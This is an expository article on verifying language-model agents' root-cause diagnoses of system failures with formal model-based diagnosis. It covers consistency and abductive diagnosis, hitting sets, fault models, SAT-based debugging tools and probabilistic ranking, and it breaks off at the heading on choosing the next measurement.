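# Checking language-model root-cause diagnoses against formal fault models

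## What a diagnosis claims and what it means to check it

Root cause analysis means finding out why a system failed. Engineers do it for websites, factory machines and aircraft, often in a hurry and with more data than anyone can read. Agents, which are language models that work in steps by calling tools and reading the results, now do some of this work. An agent can go through the evidence on a failing service and write a clear explanation of what went wrong, but the explanation may be wrong, or right only by luck. Model-based diagnosis, an older field of artificial intelligence, has a way to test such explanations, which is to write down exactly how the system should behave and then calculate whether the proposed fault fits what people observed.

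### Failures, symptoms and root causes

Much of computing's vocabulary for breakdowns comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. That wording fits practice, since investigators usually infer a fault rather than see it directly.

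When a component fails, its failure acts as a fault on every component that depends on it, and those may fail in turn. The root cause is the initial fault. The symptoms are its effects elsewhere, often in components with nothing else wrong with them. The propagation path is the chain of effects from the root cause to the symptoms.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes a large failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. The first symptom seemed to be trouble in a storage service called Workers KV, and engineers spent about an hour and a half trying to restore it. A change to database permissions had made a query return duplicate rows, the duplicates pushed a configuration file past a limit of 200 entries, and the software that routes traffic failed when it loaded the file, which in turn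 disrupted Workers KV. Choosing a single root cause takes some judgment even when the full sequence is known. Cloudflare calls the permissions change the trigger, but the change would have done no harm if the query had filtered its results properly.

Investigators work from telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* lists three kinds. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as the share of requests that fail. Logs are time-stamped messages. Traces record the path of a single request from service to service.

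Telemetry only shows what happened, so working out what should have happened requires a system model, which is an explicit, machine-readable description of the system's parts, their connections and how they behave. In *Model-Based Reasoning* (1988), Davis and Hamscher start from the observation that it helps to know how something was supposed to work before asking why it stopped. Given a model, a program can calculate what a healthy system would do and compare that with the telemetry. Some models also include a fault model, which describes how a faulty component behaves.

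### How an agent investigates

An agent starts from an alert or a short description of the trouble. It then repeats a loop of thought, action and observation, in which the model writes down what it needs to find out, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next call accordingly (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*). Some agents send database queries to a telemetry store. In RCA-Agent, as summarised in *EviRCA* (2026), a planner instructs an executor, which writes and runs Python code over the raw data. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, compared agents on a shared language model, and the three most accurate averaged between 45 and 54 rounds of tool calls per incident. At the end, the agent names a component and describes how the trouble spread from it. The agents in *Beyond Fault Localization* were free to draw links between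 services they had never queried, so this description need not match the investigation.

An agent's answer is a hypothesis until somebody tests it. It usually has the form "A due to B", where A is an already visible effect and B is the diagnosis. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on reports of cloud incidents, contains a case where a model correctly named file uploads as the affected function but attributed the problem to a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic. Scoring methods that count shared words still rated the answer highly because it described A well.

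### A small example

Suppose a shop runs four services: a front end F, an orders service O, a catalogue service C and a database D. F calls O and C, which both call D. F and O start returning errors, while C looks healthy. An agent finds timeouts on calls to D in O's log. It concludes that D is down, that O fails because it cannot reach its data, and that F fails because O does.

The diagnosis is plausible because both failing services depend on D, the log messages are real, and many outages start in a database.

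A fault in D would explain the errors in F and O, but the agent overlooked the absence of errors in C. C depends on the same database, so if D were down, C should be failing too. *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) describes two grounds for ruling out a suspect: it cannot explain the discrepancies that people observed, or its misbehaviour would imply discrepancies that they did not observe. The second ground rules out D. A fault inside O is a better explanation because it would produce errors in O and F but not in C.

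But C's health is unreliable evidence about D. Hamscher and Davis warn that the intuition "normal output, therefore normal component and normal inputs" is "rarely correct". It assumes that one can tell a component's inputs from its output alone, and that a faulty component misbehaves on every input. Either assumption can fail in the shop. C might be answering from a cache, a stored copy of earlier results, without touching D at all, or D might be failing only on the queries that O sends. MIT's lecture slides *Model Based Reasoning* (2006) include a page headed "Corroboration Proves Nothing", because a normal result may only mean that nobody has triggered the problem yet. Lu and colleagues found a more basic error that recurs among agents, which is reading silence as health. C may have shown no errors that afternoon only because it received no requests.

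So C's health rules out D only if C was handling requests, those requests needed D, and a faulty D fails for all its callers. We can write such assumptions down in a system model.

### Five kinds of check

"We checked the diagnosis" can mean at least five things, and they differ a lot in how much they establish.

The least demanding check is to confirm that the cited evidence exists. Agents sometimes invent alerts, metrics, logs or traces that appear nowhere in the material they received, and Riddell and colleagues put such fabricated evidence first in their list of 16 reasoning failures. A program can catch this by looking up each cited item. In the shop, the agent passes this check because O's log does contain timeouts on calls to D. The check doesn't establish what those timeouts mean. O records a timeout when a call doesn't return, and a fault in O's own connection handling could produce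 the same message.

The next check is consistency, meaning that the model and the observations allow the suspect to be faulty while every other component works. A model might describe only healthy behaviour, by stating that a working service gives good answers if the services it calls do. This rules out F and C as single faults, since neither could make O fail. It doesn't rule out D, because the model doesn't describe how a faulty D behaves, and D might answer C but ignore O. If we add a fault model in which a faulty D returns errors to every caller, and a service that receives errors returns errors, then a fault in D is inconsistent with C's health, and O is the only single fault left. The same hypothesis, with the same telemetry, can therefore pass or fail depending on how the modeller describes a faulty database, and a hypothesis can pass simply because the model has too little detail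 to contradict it.

A stricter test is whether the hypothesis implies the symptoms. Poole's *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* (1989) distinguishes consistency-based diagnoses, which need only be compatible with the observations, from abductive diagnoses, which must imply them when combined with background knowledge. "D is faulty" implies no symptoms until someone specifies how D fails. "A lock in D blocks every query to the orders table" does imply errors in O and F, and it leaves C running as long as C reads other tables. But "O's latest release crashes on every order" implies the same errors, so several competing diagnoses can pass this test.

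A false diagnosis can explain more of the symptoms than the true one. During Cloudflare's outage, the company's status page also went down, although it ran entirely outside Cloudflare's own infrastructure. Some engineers suspected an attack on both targets, which would have explained both failures. The actual cause was a bad configuration file, which explained only the outage. Cloudflare attributes the status page failure to coincidence.

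One can choose between rival diagnoses by calculating the posterior probability of each fault, which is its probability given the observations. Suppose that bad releases of O are three times as common as locks on the orders table, that either would certainly produce these symptoms, and that nothing else could. Then the bad release has a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. The frequencies may come from a different period or system, and other causes are hard to rule out in real software. But the calculation makes these assumptions explicit, so a critic can see which one to dispute.

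The last kind of check is to intervene by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the symptoms go away. Cloudflare's engineers tried an older version of the configuration file, saw the software recover, and then sent that version to the whole network. This is the only one of the five checks that gathers new evidence from the system, and it can be quick. The MIT slides describe an engineer who makes a few measurements on a faulty circuit board, swaps a chip and fixes the board. They contrast this with a program that simulates the board for a day and concludes that any of 40 chips or 400 wires could be responsible.

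Interventions can also mislead. Earlier in the outage, Cloudflare rerouted Workers KV around the failing software, and errors dropped even though the root cause was still in place. For part of the day the network was also recovering and failing again by itself, so an engineer who restarted something at the right moment might well have thought the restart fixed it. In the shop, going back to O's previous release would also restart O, so if the errors stop, the release may have been at fault, or O may have needed a restart.

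### Passing against a model and being true

The tests of consistency, implication and probability all check a diagnosis against a model, so their results are only as reliable as that model. Suppose the real cause in the shop is the lock on the orders table, but the modeller has allowed for only one kind of database fault, total failure. The program will reject D and accept O without making any mistake in its reasoning. The diagnosis O is correct relative to the model but false in the actual shop, where the agent that named the database had the right component.

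A failed consistency check shows only that the hypothesis, the model and the observations cannot all be right. Rejecting the hypothesis also requires trusting the model and the observations. Hamscher and Davis noted that diagnosis programs of their time commonly assumed the model's account of how components interact was complete and correct. The MIT slides list reasons why it won't be. Someone may have assembled the device wrongly, heat may carry an effect between parts that no wire connects, or the modeller may have left out detail to keep the calculation manageable.

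People also reason from faulty models. Cloudflare's network kept recovering for short periods, which its engineers considered very unusual for an internal error, and this helped lead them to suspect an attack. The recoveries happened because a query rebuilt a configuration file every five minutes on a partly updated database cluster, and the file was good or bad depending on which machine ran the query. The engineers' unwritten fault model did not include intermittent internal errors, so it made the true explanation seem less likely.

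### Reviewable and checkable

An explanation is reviewable if a competent person can read and judge it, and checkable if a program can decide by fixed rules whether it holds for a given model and set of observations. Agents are good at producing reviewable explanations. *PRAXIS* (2025), a system that combines telemetry with analysis of program code, ends each investigation with a report that cites evidence for its verdict on each service. In one example, it traces a failure to a recommendation service reading nonexistent data fields, and marks the front end as "symptom only" and the product catalogue as "unrelated". An engineer could review the report line by line, but a program that compared these labels with a system model would still have no fixed rule for deciding whether the written justification supports them.

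Riddell and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they graded agents' reasoning. They could mechanically check whether a proposed propagation path existed in their graph of the system. But the reasoning was long, loosely organised text, which they judged unsuitable for parsing into logic or causal graphs, so they had another language model, GPT-5, grade it. GPT-5 is faster than a human reviewer and quite possibly good at the task, but its grades are still a reviewer's judgements.

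A diagnosis is easier to check when it is structured. *STAR* (2026) has the agent record each piece of evidence as a separate item and its causal reasoning as a set of propagation paths, so that one can test whether each path connects, whether its times are in order and whether evidence supports it. Yet the diagnosis from the agent in the shop could pass all three tests. D does connect to O and O to F, the timeouts may well have come before F's errors, and the log lines are there. The tests cover only the path that the agent proposed, which does not include C. To take C into account, a program has to work out what else a failed database would have done, which requires a model of the whole system.

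A bare answer has the opposite problem. "D" is easy to compare with an answer key, but it gives a reviewer no reasoning to assess. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that such a label cannot show whether an agent reasoned from evidence or had "keyword luck". Detail helps a checker only if it uses terms that the fault model contains. Lu and colleagues found agents naming causes outside the set of fault states they had to choose from, which left nothing to validate the answer against. "The database seems to have been struggling" cannot be validated for the same reason. A program can check "D returned errors to every caller from 14:02 to 14:10", because if C sent D any requests in those eight minutes, C's telemetry should contain the errors.

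## Testing a diagnosis for consistency with a system model

Consistency-based diagnosis starts from a contradiction between a system model's predictions and the observed behavior. If the model and the observations are both right, something must be broken, and the task is to find which sets of components, if broken, would remove the contradiction. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gave the definitions the field still uses. "First principles" means the method works from the system's design and the observations, without using records of which parts tend to fail.

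Many earlier diagnosis programs used rules that experts had learned from experience. *Model-based Problem Solving* (Struss, 2008) gives the example "If the lights come on, the battery isn't flat", a good rule that can fail in a car with two batteries. The rule depends on the wiring, but this dependence is left implicit. A system model describes the wiring explicitly, so a modeller can update it for a different car.

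### The definitions

Reiter describes a system using COMPONENTS, a finite list of the parts that might be broken, and SD, the system description, which is a set of logical sentences about how the parts behave and connect. Another set of sentences, OBS, records the observations. SD uses the predicate AB, for "abnormal", where AB(c) means that component c is broken and ¬AB(c) means that it works.

Take the shop again, with its front end F, orders service O, catalogue service C and database D. Four sentences describe its healthy behaviour, where good(X) means that X gives good answers:

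- ¬AB(D) → good(D)
- ¬AB(O) ∧ good(D) → good(O)
- ¬AB(C) ∧ good(D) → good(C)
- ¬AB(F) ∧ good(O) ∧ good(C) → good(F)

The second sentence means "if O works and D gives good answers, then O gives good answers". OBS contains ¬good(F), ¬good(O) and good(C). If all four services work, the first two sentences imply good(O), which contradicts the observation ¬good(O).

A diagnosis is a set of components, Δ, whose failure removes the contradiction. Formally, Δ is a diagnosis if the sentences in

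SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) for every c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) for every other component}

can all be true together. In the shop, {O} and {D} both qualify. So does {O, D, F}, and so does the set of all four services, which helps nobody. Reiter therefore adds a principle of parsimony and keeps only the minimal sets, the ones that stop working as diagnoses if any component is taken out. (He reserves the word "diagnosis" for these. Later authors mostly call them minimal diagnoses, which is less confusing.)

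A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working. The contradiction in the shop used only two health assumptions, ¬AB(O) and ¬AB(D), so {O, D} is a conflict.

The definitions imply that a diagnosis exists only if SD and OBS are consistent under some assignment of health and failure. If no assignment makes them consistent, the model or the observations must be wrong. This test could help detect bad models, but it rarely does for a model like the shop's, because assuming that everything is broken removes every prediction that the observations could contradict.

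For the consistency test, engineers can write the model in any form that lets a program decide whether a given behaviour contradicts it. Struss points out that they can use equations, state machines or whatever else suits the system, and calls logic an inappropriate modelling language for most applications.

### Three multipliers and two adders

The field's standard example is a small circuit with inputs a = 3, b = 2, c = 2, d = 3 and e = 3. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) works through it in detail.

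| Component | Computes | Value if everything works |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | a × c | 6 |
| M2 | b × d | 6 |
| M3 | c × e | 6 |
| A1 | M1 + M2 | 12 |
| A2 | M2 + M3 | 12 |

The outputs of A1 and A2 should both be 12. A1's output reads 10 and A2's reads 12.

The first conflict comes from the wrong output. If M1 and M2 work, they each produce 6, and if A1 works too, it produces 12. A1 actually produced 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict.

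The other conflict is less obvious because it involves the correct output. A1's output reads 10, so if A1 works, its two inputs add up to 10. If M1 works, it supplied 6, so M2 must have supplied 4. M2 also feeds A2. If M3 works, it supplies 6, and if A2 works, it adds 4 and 6 and produces 10. But A2's output reads 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict. M2 isn't in it because we never assumed that M2 works.

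An engineer who looked only at the wrong output would suspect M1, M2 or A1. The correct output rules out M2 as the only faulty component, because a fault in M2 large enough to make the first sum wrong would also have made the second wrong. We used the catalogue service's healthy reading in the same way in the shop example, but here we can calculate exactly what the healthy reading should be.

### From conflicts to diagnoses

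A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that contains at least one member of each. Reiter's central theorem is that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

If Δ is a diagnosis, all the components outside Δ can work at once, so every conflict must have a member in Δ. Conversely, suppose that Δ is a minimal hitting set. The components outside Δ don't contain a whole conflict, so they can all be working. No member of Δ can be working along with them, because the remaining members would then hit every conflict and Δ would not be minimal. So if everything outside Δ works, all of Δ must be broken, which makes Δ a diagnosis.

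In the circuit, M1 and A1 each belong to both conflicts, so either can explain the readings alone. M2 belongs only to the first conflict and needs a partner from the second, which can be M3 or A2. That gives four minimal diagnoses, and the arithmetic fixes what the broken parts must have done in each:

| Diagnosis | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| {M1} | M1 produced 4 instead of 6 |
| {A1} | A1 produced 10 instead of 12 |
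| {M2, M3} | M2 produced 4, and M3 produced 8, which hid the error from A2's output |
| {M2, A2} | M2 produced 4, and A2 added 4 and 6 to get 12 |

Reiter's algorithm finds such sets by building a hitting-set tree. Each node represents a set of components assumed to be broken, and the root's set is empty. At each node, a solver checks whether all the other components can be working. If they can, the node is a diagnosis and that branch ends. If they can't, the solver returns a conflict among them, and the algorithm adds a branch for each component in the conflict.

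For the circuit, the solver might first return {M1, M2, A1}, which gives three branches. M1 and A1 are each a diagnosis on their own. On the M2 branch, the solver returns {M1, M3, A1, A2}. Adding M1 or A1 to M2 would only give a larger version of a diagnosis already found, so the algorithm closes those two branches without calling the solver. Adding M3 or A2 gives the last two diagnoses, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. The search takes six solver calls, whereas a blind search would have 32 sets to try. The tree grows level by level, so the algorithm finds single faults before double faults, and an engineer who thinks triple faults are too unlikely to consider can stop after the second level.

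The algorithm as published can discard a genuine diagnosis, as Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (1989). A solver may return a conflict with unnecessary members, and if it later returns a smaller version of that conflict, the algorithm prunes the branches that the smaller version makes redundant. In their example, the conflicts are {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, and the minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. The tree can reach {a, b} by choosing a and then b, or b and then a, so the algorithm closes the second route as a duplicate. When the solver later returns {b}, showing that the first conflict did not need a, the algorithm deletes every branch that began with a, including the only remaining copy of {a, b}.

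Greiner and colleagues replaced the tree with a graph in which both routes lead to one shared node, so the node remains if either route is removed. The bug can only appear when the solver returns conflicts that aren't minimal. Still, if an agent had proposed {a, b}, we would have rejected a correct diagnosis by comparing it with the incomplete list, but accepted it by testing it directly.

### What a model of healthy behaviour lets through

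The circuit has five components, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of working and broken parts. The two readings rule out only five of them: no fault, M2 alone, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 and A2 together. The other 27 pass the consistency test.

The consistency test is lenient because the system model describes only correct behaviour. De Kleer and Williams saw this as an advantage because nobody has to write fault models, and they assumed that a broken component's output carries no information. With such a model, if a diagnosis passes the test, adding broken components to it gives another diagnosis that passes, so an agent that blamed every component would pass.

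Fault models make a diagnosis more specific. Console and Torasso (2006), in *Automated Diagnosis*, give the example of an AND gate, which should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the inputs are 0 and 1 and the output is 1, a model of healthy behaviour supports only the conclusion that the gate is not OK. With fault models, a program can also check which kind of failure would produce that output.

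A fault model can rule out most of the multiplier circuit's minimal diagnoses. Suppose the circuit passes numbers in binary and a broken component always has exactly one output wire stuck at 0 or 1. M1 could then output 4 (0100) instead of 6 (0110), because only one digit differs. A1 could not output 10 (1010) instead of 12 (1100), because two digits differ. M3 and A2 would also need more than one wrong digit, so {M1} is the only one of the four minimal diagnoses left. However, if two of A1's output wires had failed at once, this fault model would have excluded the correct diagnosis.

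A model that describes only how healthy parts behave can accept physically impossible diagnoses. In a simplified version of the car's electrics, one battery feeds the starter, the rear lights and the headlights. The driver turns the key, and the starter doesn't move although all the lights are on. In the model, a working battery supplies voltage, a working starter turns exactly when it has voltage, and working lights shine exactly when they have voltage. The two minimal diagnoses are {starter} and {battery, rear lights, headlights}. In the second, the battery is dead and both sets of lights are broken in such a way that they shine without electricity. The model allows this because it doesn't describe what broken lights do.

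*"Physical Negation" Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine* (Struss and Dressler, 1989) addresses this weakness by adding fault models to de Kleer and Williams's program, so that it can test whether a component's possible faults would account for the observations. *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models* (Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl, 1990) proposes a lighter approach that states only what cannot happen. For the car, it is enough to add that lights without voltage never shine, whether broken or not. Since the lights are shining, there must be voltage, and {starter} is the only minimal diagnosis left.

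That result does not account for a weak battery, which can often light the lamps but not turn the starter, because the starter needs far more current. The model cannot represent a weak battery because it treats voltage as either present or absent. The added sentence about lights is true and removed a ridiculous diagnosis, but it also removed the only diagnosis that contained the battery.

Fault models complicate the check because they can rule out a combination of faults even when each fault alone remains possible. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) considers two inverters in a row, I1 and I2, which should each turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0, so the final output should be 0, but it is 1. If the model covers only healthy behaviour, I1, I2 or both may be broken. Suppose the model also specifies that a broken inverter either has its output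 stuck at 0 or passes its input through. A broken I2 can then output 1 only if it receives 1 from I1, but a broken I1 with an input of 0 always outputs 0. The inverters therefore cannot both be broken, although either one alone could be.

When the system model includes fault models, adding a component to a diagnosis can make it invalid, so the minimal diagnoses no longer represent all the others. de Kleer and colleagues suggest listing kernel diagnoses instead. These name some components as broken and some as working, and leave a component unspecified only if its condition makes no difference. For the inverters with fault models, the kernel diagnoses are "I1 broken and I2 working" and "I1 working and I2 broken".

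The inverter argument also depends on the list of faults being complete. If inverters can fail in a third way, the double fault may be possible. A modeller can guard against this by adding an "unknown fault" with no described behaviour, but then the logic excludes nothing. de Kleer and colleagues note that the program Sherlock avoids this problem by giving unknown faults a very small probability, which makes such diagnoses unlikely rather than impossible.

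### Requiring a diagnosis to imply the symptoms

Abductive diagnoses, which must imply the symptoms, can differ from the minimal diagnoses that a consistency test gives. Poole's *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* compares the two approaches using two batteries in series. A healthy battery gives between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, a flat one between 0.3 and 1.2, and a shorted one zero. Suppose the pair reads 1.456 volts in total.

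Two healthy batteries would give at least 2.4 volts, so at least one is faulty. A consistency-based program that assumes batteries are healthy wherever possible produces two minimal diagnoses, a fault in the first battery or a fault in the second. If either battery is healthy, the other has at most about 0.256 volts, which is too low for a flat battery, so it must be shorted. An abductive program looks for specific faults that would produce the measured voltage. It finds the same two explanations and a third in which both batteries are flat.

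People often fit batteries in pairs and run them down together, so two flat batteries may well be the most likely explanation. The consistency-based program leaves it out because it involves two broken components when one would be enough. This preference for fewer faults, called minimality, works well when faults are independent and rare. It's harder to defend in a data centre, where one bad release can break twenty services.

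Abduction requires more work from the modeller, because each hypothesis must be specific enough to predict the reading. If the true fault is missing from the model, an abductive program may find no explanation, or only wrong ones. A consistency-based program with no fault models can still name the right component, because it only has to detect that the component isn't behaving as it should.

On the other hand, new faults are easier to add to an abductive model. *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* gives the example of discovering a few undersized batteries, which produce 0.5 to 0.8 volts, in the stock. The modeller only has to add one hypothesis and one fact to the abductive model. A consistency-based model that uses faults has to state that its list of faults is complete, so the modeller must rewrite that statement and every rule that covers the same range of voltages.

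Console and Torasso (1991), in *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis*, place the two approaches in one framework with a range of definitions between them, and relate how restrictive a definition is to how complete the model is. For instance, a diagnosis might have to imply the errors in the orders service but only be consistent with the rest of the telemetry. This seems sensible for software, where engineers often know a few failure modes very well and many others hardly at all.

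### What it costs to check one proposal

Testing a single proposed diagnosis takes one consistency check. A solver tests whether the sentences can all be true when the proposed components are marked as broken and the rest as working. No program can decide this in every case for full first-order logic, but it can be decided for Boolean circuits and linear equations. For simple if-then rules like the shop's, the check takes time roughly proportional to the size of the model.

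Proving that a proposal is minimal takes a little more computation. If the model describes only healthy behaviour, the program can mark each proposed component as working, one at a time, and check that the contradiction returns, which takes k extra checks for k components. This shortcut fails with fault models, for the reason shown in the inverter example, and in the worst case the program has to test every smaller combination. This adds little work when a proposal has only one or two components.

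Listing all the minimal diagnoses can take far more work than testing one. If a system has 20 conflicts, each containing two components that appear in no other conflict, a minimal diagnosis contains exactly one component from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ minimal diagnoses, over a million. Testing one of them and proving it minimal would take 21 checks. Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*, note that computing minimal diagnoses is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

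The time needed to find even one diagnosis depends on how the model describes faults. For models made of Horn clauses, a type of if-then rule, Friedrich and colleagues showed that a program can find a first diagnosis in polynomial time if the model uses statements of physical impossibility, but needs exponential time in the worst case if it uses fault models. Finding all diagnoses takes exponential time in the worst case with either.

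This helps anyone who wants to check an agent's work, because the agent finds the candidate, which can take a long search, and the solver only has to test it. A failed test is useful too, because the solver can return a conflict that includes none of the components the agent blamed. If an agent blamed M2 alone, the solver would return M1, M3, A1 and A2, which cannot all be working, and the agent could look for the missing fault among them.

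A pass is much less informative, because 27 of the circuit's 32 combinations pass. Requiring minimality cuts the 27 to four, which rules out the agent that blames everything but leaves {M1} and {A1} equally acceptable. An engineer could also check whether the proposed component must be broken in every diagnosis. For a model of healthy behaviour, this takes a single call that assumes M1 works, assumes nothing about the other components, and tests for a contradiction. The circuit produces no contradiction, because A1 could be to blame. The agent that answers "M1" has therefore given a consistent and minimal diagnosis, but it would need another measurement, or some knowledge of which parts fail more often, to justify choosing M1 over A1.

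### Satisfiability solvers and failing programs

Many current tools translate the problem into Boolean satisfiability. A satisfiability solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. If there are none, the solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a part of the formula that is contradictory on its own. The health assumptions in that core form a conflict.

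A tool can compute diagnoses directly with maximum satisfiability, in which a solver must satisfy every hard clause and as many soft clauses as it can. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) makes the system model and the observations hard, and adds one soft clause per component stating that the component is healthy. The diagnosis is the set of components whose soft clauses the solver leaves unsatisfied. In satisfiability research, a minimal diagnosis is called a minimal correction subset and a minimal conflict is called a minimal unsatisfiable subset, so diagnosis programs can reuse many existing methods.

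The tool CFaults finds bugs in C programs. The components are the program's statements, and the observations are its failing tests. CFaults adds a switch to each statement so that the solver can turn that statement off. If the solver turns off the condition of an if-statement, it can choose either branch. A separate tool then converts the program into a formula, with a limit on how many times each loop can run.

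Their example is a short program that should print the largest of three numbers, with wrong conditions on lines 5, 8 and 11. It fails three tests:

- With 1, 2 and 3 it prints nothing. Changing the outcome of line 11 would make it print 3.
- With 6, 2 and 1 it prints 1. Line 5 has to let the 6 through and line 11 has to hold back the 1.
- With −1, 3 and 1 it prints nothing again, and changing line 8 would fix it.

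No single test requires all three lines to change. BugAssist, an older tool, diagnoses each test separately and picks the most frequent answer. It chose lines 4 and 13, which read the input and print the third number, because without the reading step the solver can give the input any value. SNIPER, another older tool, combines the diagnoses from each test in every possible way. It found the right three lines but produced 1,297 combinations. CFaults makes a copy of the program for each failing test, lets all the copies share one set of switches, and solves them as a single problem, so any solution has to repair every failing test at once.

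Orvalho and colleagues report that CFaults found faults in 31 percent more C programs than BugAssist and 36 percent more than SNIPER, across one industrial collection and one of programming exercises. On Boolean circuits, CFaults was generally slower than HSD, which builds up hitting sets from one observation at a time, and it handled 6 percent fewer circuits.

CFaults looks for diagnoses with the fewest broken components and stops once the next one would need more. On the multiplier circuit, that procedure would list {M1} and {A1} but neither of the double faults. If an agent proposed {M2, M3}, its proposal would not be on the list, even though it is a minimal diagnosis and would pass a direct consistency test.

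The multiplier circuit's model is its design, which is separate from the faulty physical circuit. In debugging, however, the model comes from the faulty code itself, and the tests define correct behaviour. A diagnosis is then a set of statements that someone could change to make those tests pass. These may differ from the statements a programmer would call wrong, and different tests could give a different diagnosis.

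Sharing one set of switches assumes that a component is broken in every test or in none. This is reasonable for a program's text, which stays the same between tests, but many faults in running systems come and go. According to Hipler and colleagues, one diagnosis should fit all the observations when components last much longer than the observations, as in most circuits. When components fail intermittently, like an unreliable router, a temporal diagnosis has to list each broken component and when it was broken. Their tool supports both kinds of diagnosis and runs alongside the system it monitors, but so far they have tried it only on two benchmark circuits. Cloudflare's intermittent outage would need a temporal diagnosis.

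### Whether a diagnosis is a cause

People usually want a root cause analysis to tell them what caused the failure, but the definition of a diagnosis doesn't mention causes. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects diagnosis to actual causality, a theory first proposed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl about what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Something is a counterfactual cause if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. More broadly, it is an actual cause if changing it would have changed the outcome after certain other changes that were not enough on their own. Those other changes make up its contingency set.

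Bertossi applies these definitions to the health assumptions in a model of correct behaviour. The outcome to explain is the contradiction between the model, the observations and the assumption that every component works. He shows that a component is a counterfactual cause exactly when it is a diagnosis by itself, and an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis. The rest of that minimal diagnosis is the component's contingency set.

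In the multiplier circuit, M1 and A1 are counterfactual causes. M2 is an actual cause with either {M3} or {A2} as its contingency set, and M3 and A2 are actual causes with {M2} as theirs. The responsibility score, 1/(1 + the size of the smallest contingency set), is 1 for M1 and A1 and 1/2 for the other three. One could rank suspects by this score, but it measures how few other faults must accompany a suspect's fault, not how often components fail.

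In this theory, a diagnosis is a cause of the contradiction among the sentences, which is different from causing the wrong reading on the bench. M1 and A1 both get the top score, although a fault in either one would be enough and there may well be only one fault. If A1 is the broken part, M1 had no role in the failure, but it is still a counterfactual cause of the contradiction.

Bertossi also points out that a purely logical model doesn't distinguish causes from effects. For example, the derivation of the second conflict runs backwards from the reading of 10 at A1's output to the conclusion that M2 must have produced 4. The calculation is valid, but A1 has no influence on M2, because the signal only travels from M2 to A1. To represent direction, he uses causal networks, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each equation applies only in the direction of its arrow.

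A causal network still would not show whether M1 or A1 is broken, since a fault in either would produce the same two readings. An engineer could test this by replacing M1. If A1's output then read 12, that would be good evidence that M1 had caused the wrong reading. Switching ¬AB(M1) to AB(M1) in a solver shows only that a broken M1 is consistent with the readings.

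## Ranking the remaining faults and choosing the next test

The consistency test left four minimal diagnoses for the multiplier circuit, with no logical reason to prefer one over another. De Kleer and Williams built a program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), that also uses the probability that each component fails. This lets it rank the diagnoses and work out which measurement would best narrow them down.

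### From failure rates to posterior probabilities

If each of the five components fails independently with probability 0.01, the probability of a diagnosis before any readings is the product of 0.01 for each broken component and 0.99 for each working one. The probability is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096, for {M1}, and 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.000097, for {M2, M3}. Each single fault is 99 times as likely as each double fault.

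Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after the readings:

P(diagnosis | readings) = P(readings | diagnosis) × P(diagnosis) / P(readings)

The first term on the right is the likelihood, which is the probability of the readings if the diagnosis is true. GDE sets it to 0 if the diagnosis contradicts a reading and to 1 if it predicts that reading. If the diagnosis predicts nothing about a quantity that has m possible values, GDE uses 1/m. Dividing by P(readings) makes the probabilities of the diagnoses add up to 1.

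If we consider only the four minimal diagnoses and assume the readings are equally likely under each, their relative weights are 99, 99, 1 and 1. {M1} and {A1} each have a probability of 99/200, or 0.495, and each double fault has a probability of 0.005.

Neither simplification changes the ranking. De Kleer and Williams include all 27 combinations that pass the consistency test and get 0.478 for each single fault. Most of the remainder is for pairs like {M1, A1}, whose second fault isn't needed to explain the readings. To check the effect of the likelihoods, suppose a broken component is equally likely to output any of 16 values. A single fault has a 1 in 16 chance of producing the readings, but a double fault has a 1 in 256 chance because both broken components must output particular values. Each double fault's share would fall from 0.005 to about 0.0003. De Kleer and Williams call their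 own 1/m estimate "suspect", but say that replacing it with 1 rarely affects how many measurements the program needs.

M1 and A1 tie because they were given the same failure rate. If multipliers failed three times as often as adders, the same readings would give M1 a probability of about 75 percent and A1 about 25 percent. So an agent that answered "M1" could have a 50 or 75 percent chance of being right, depending on failure rates it may never have looked up.

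The most probable diagnosis doesn't always contain the component most likely to be broken. Suppose the diagnosis {A} has probability 0.4, and {B, C} and {B, D} have probability 0.3 each. Then {A} is the most probable diagnosis, but B is the component most likely to be broken, with probability 0.6. Someone who has to explain the failure might want the most probable diagnosis, while someone choosing a spare part to bring might want the component most likely to be broken.

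### Choosing the next measurement

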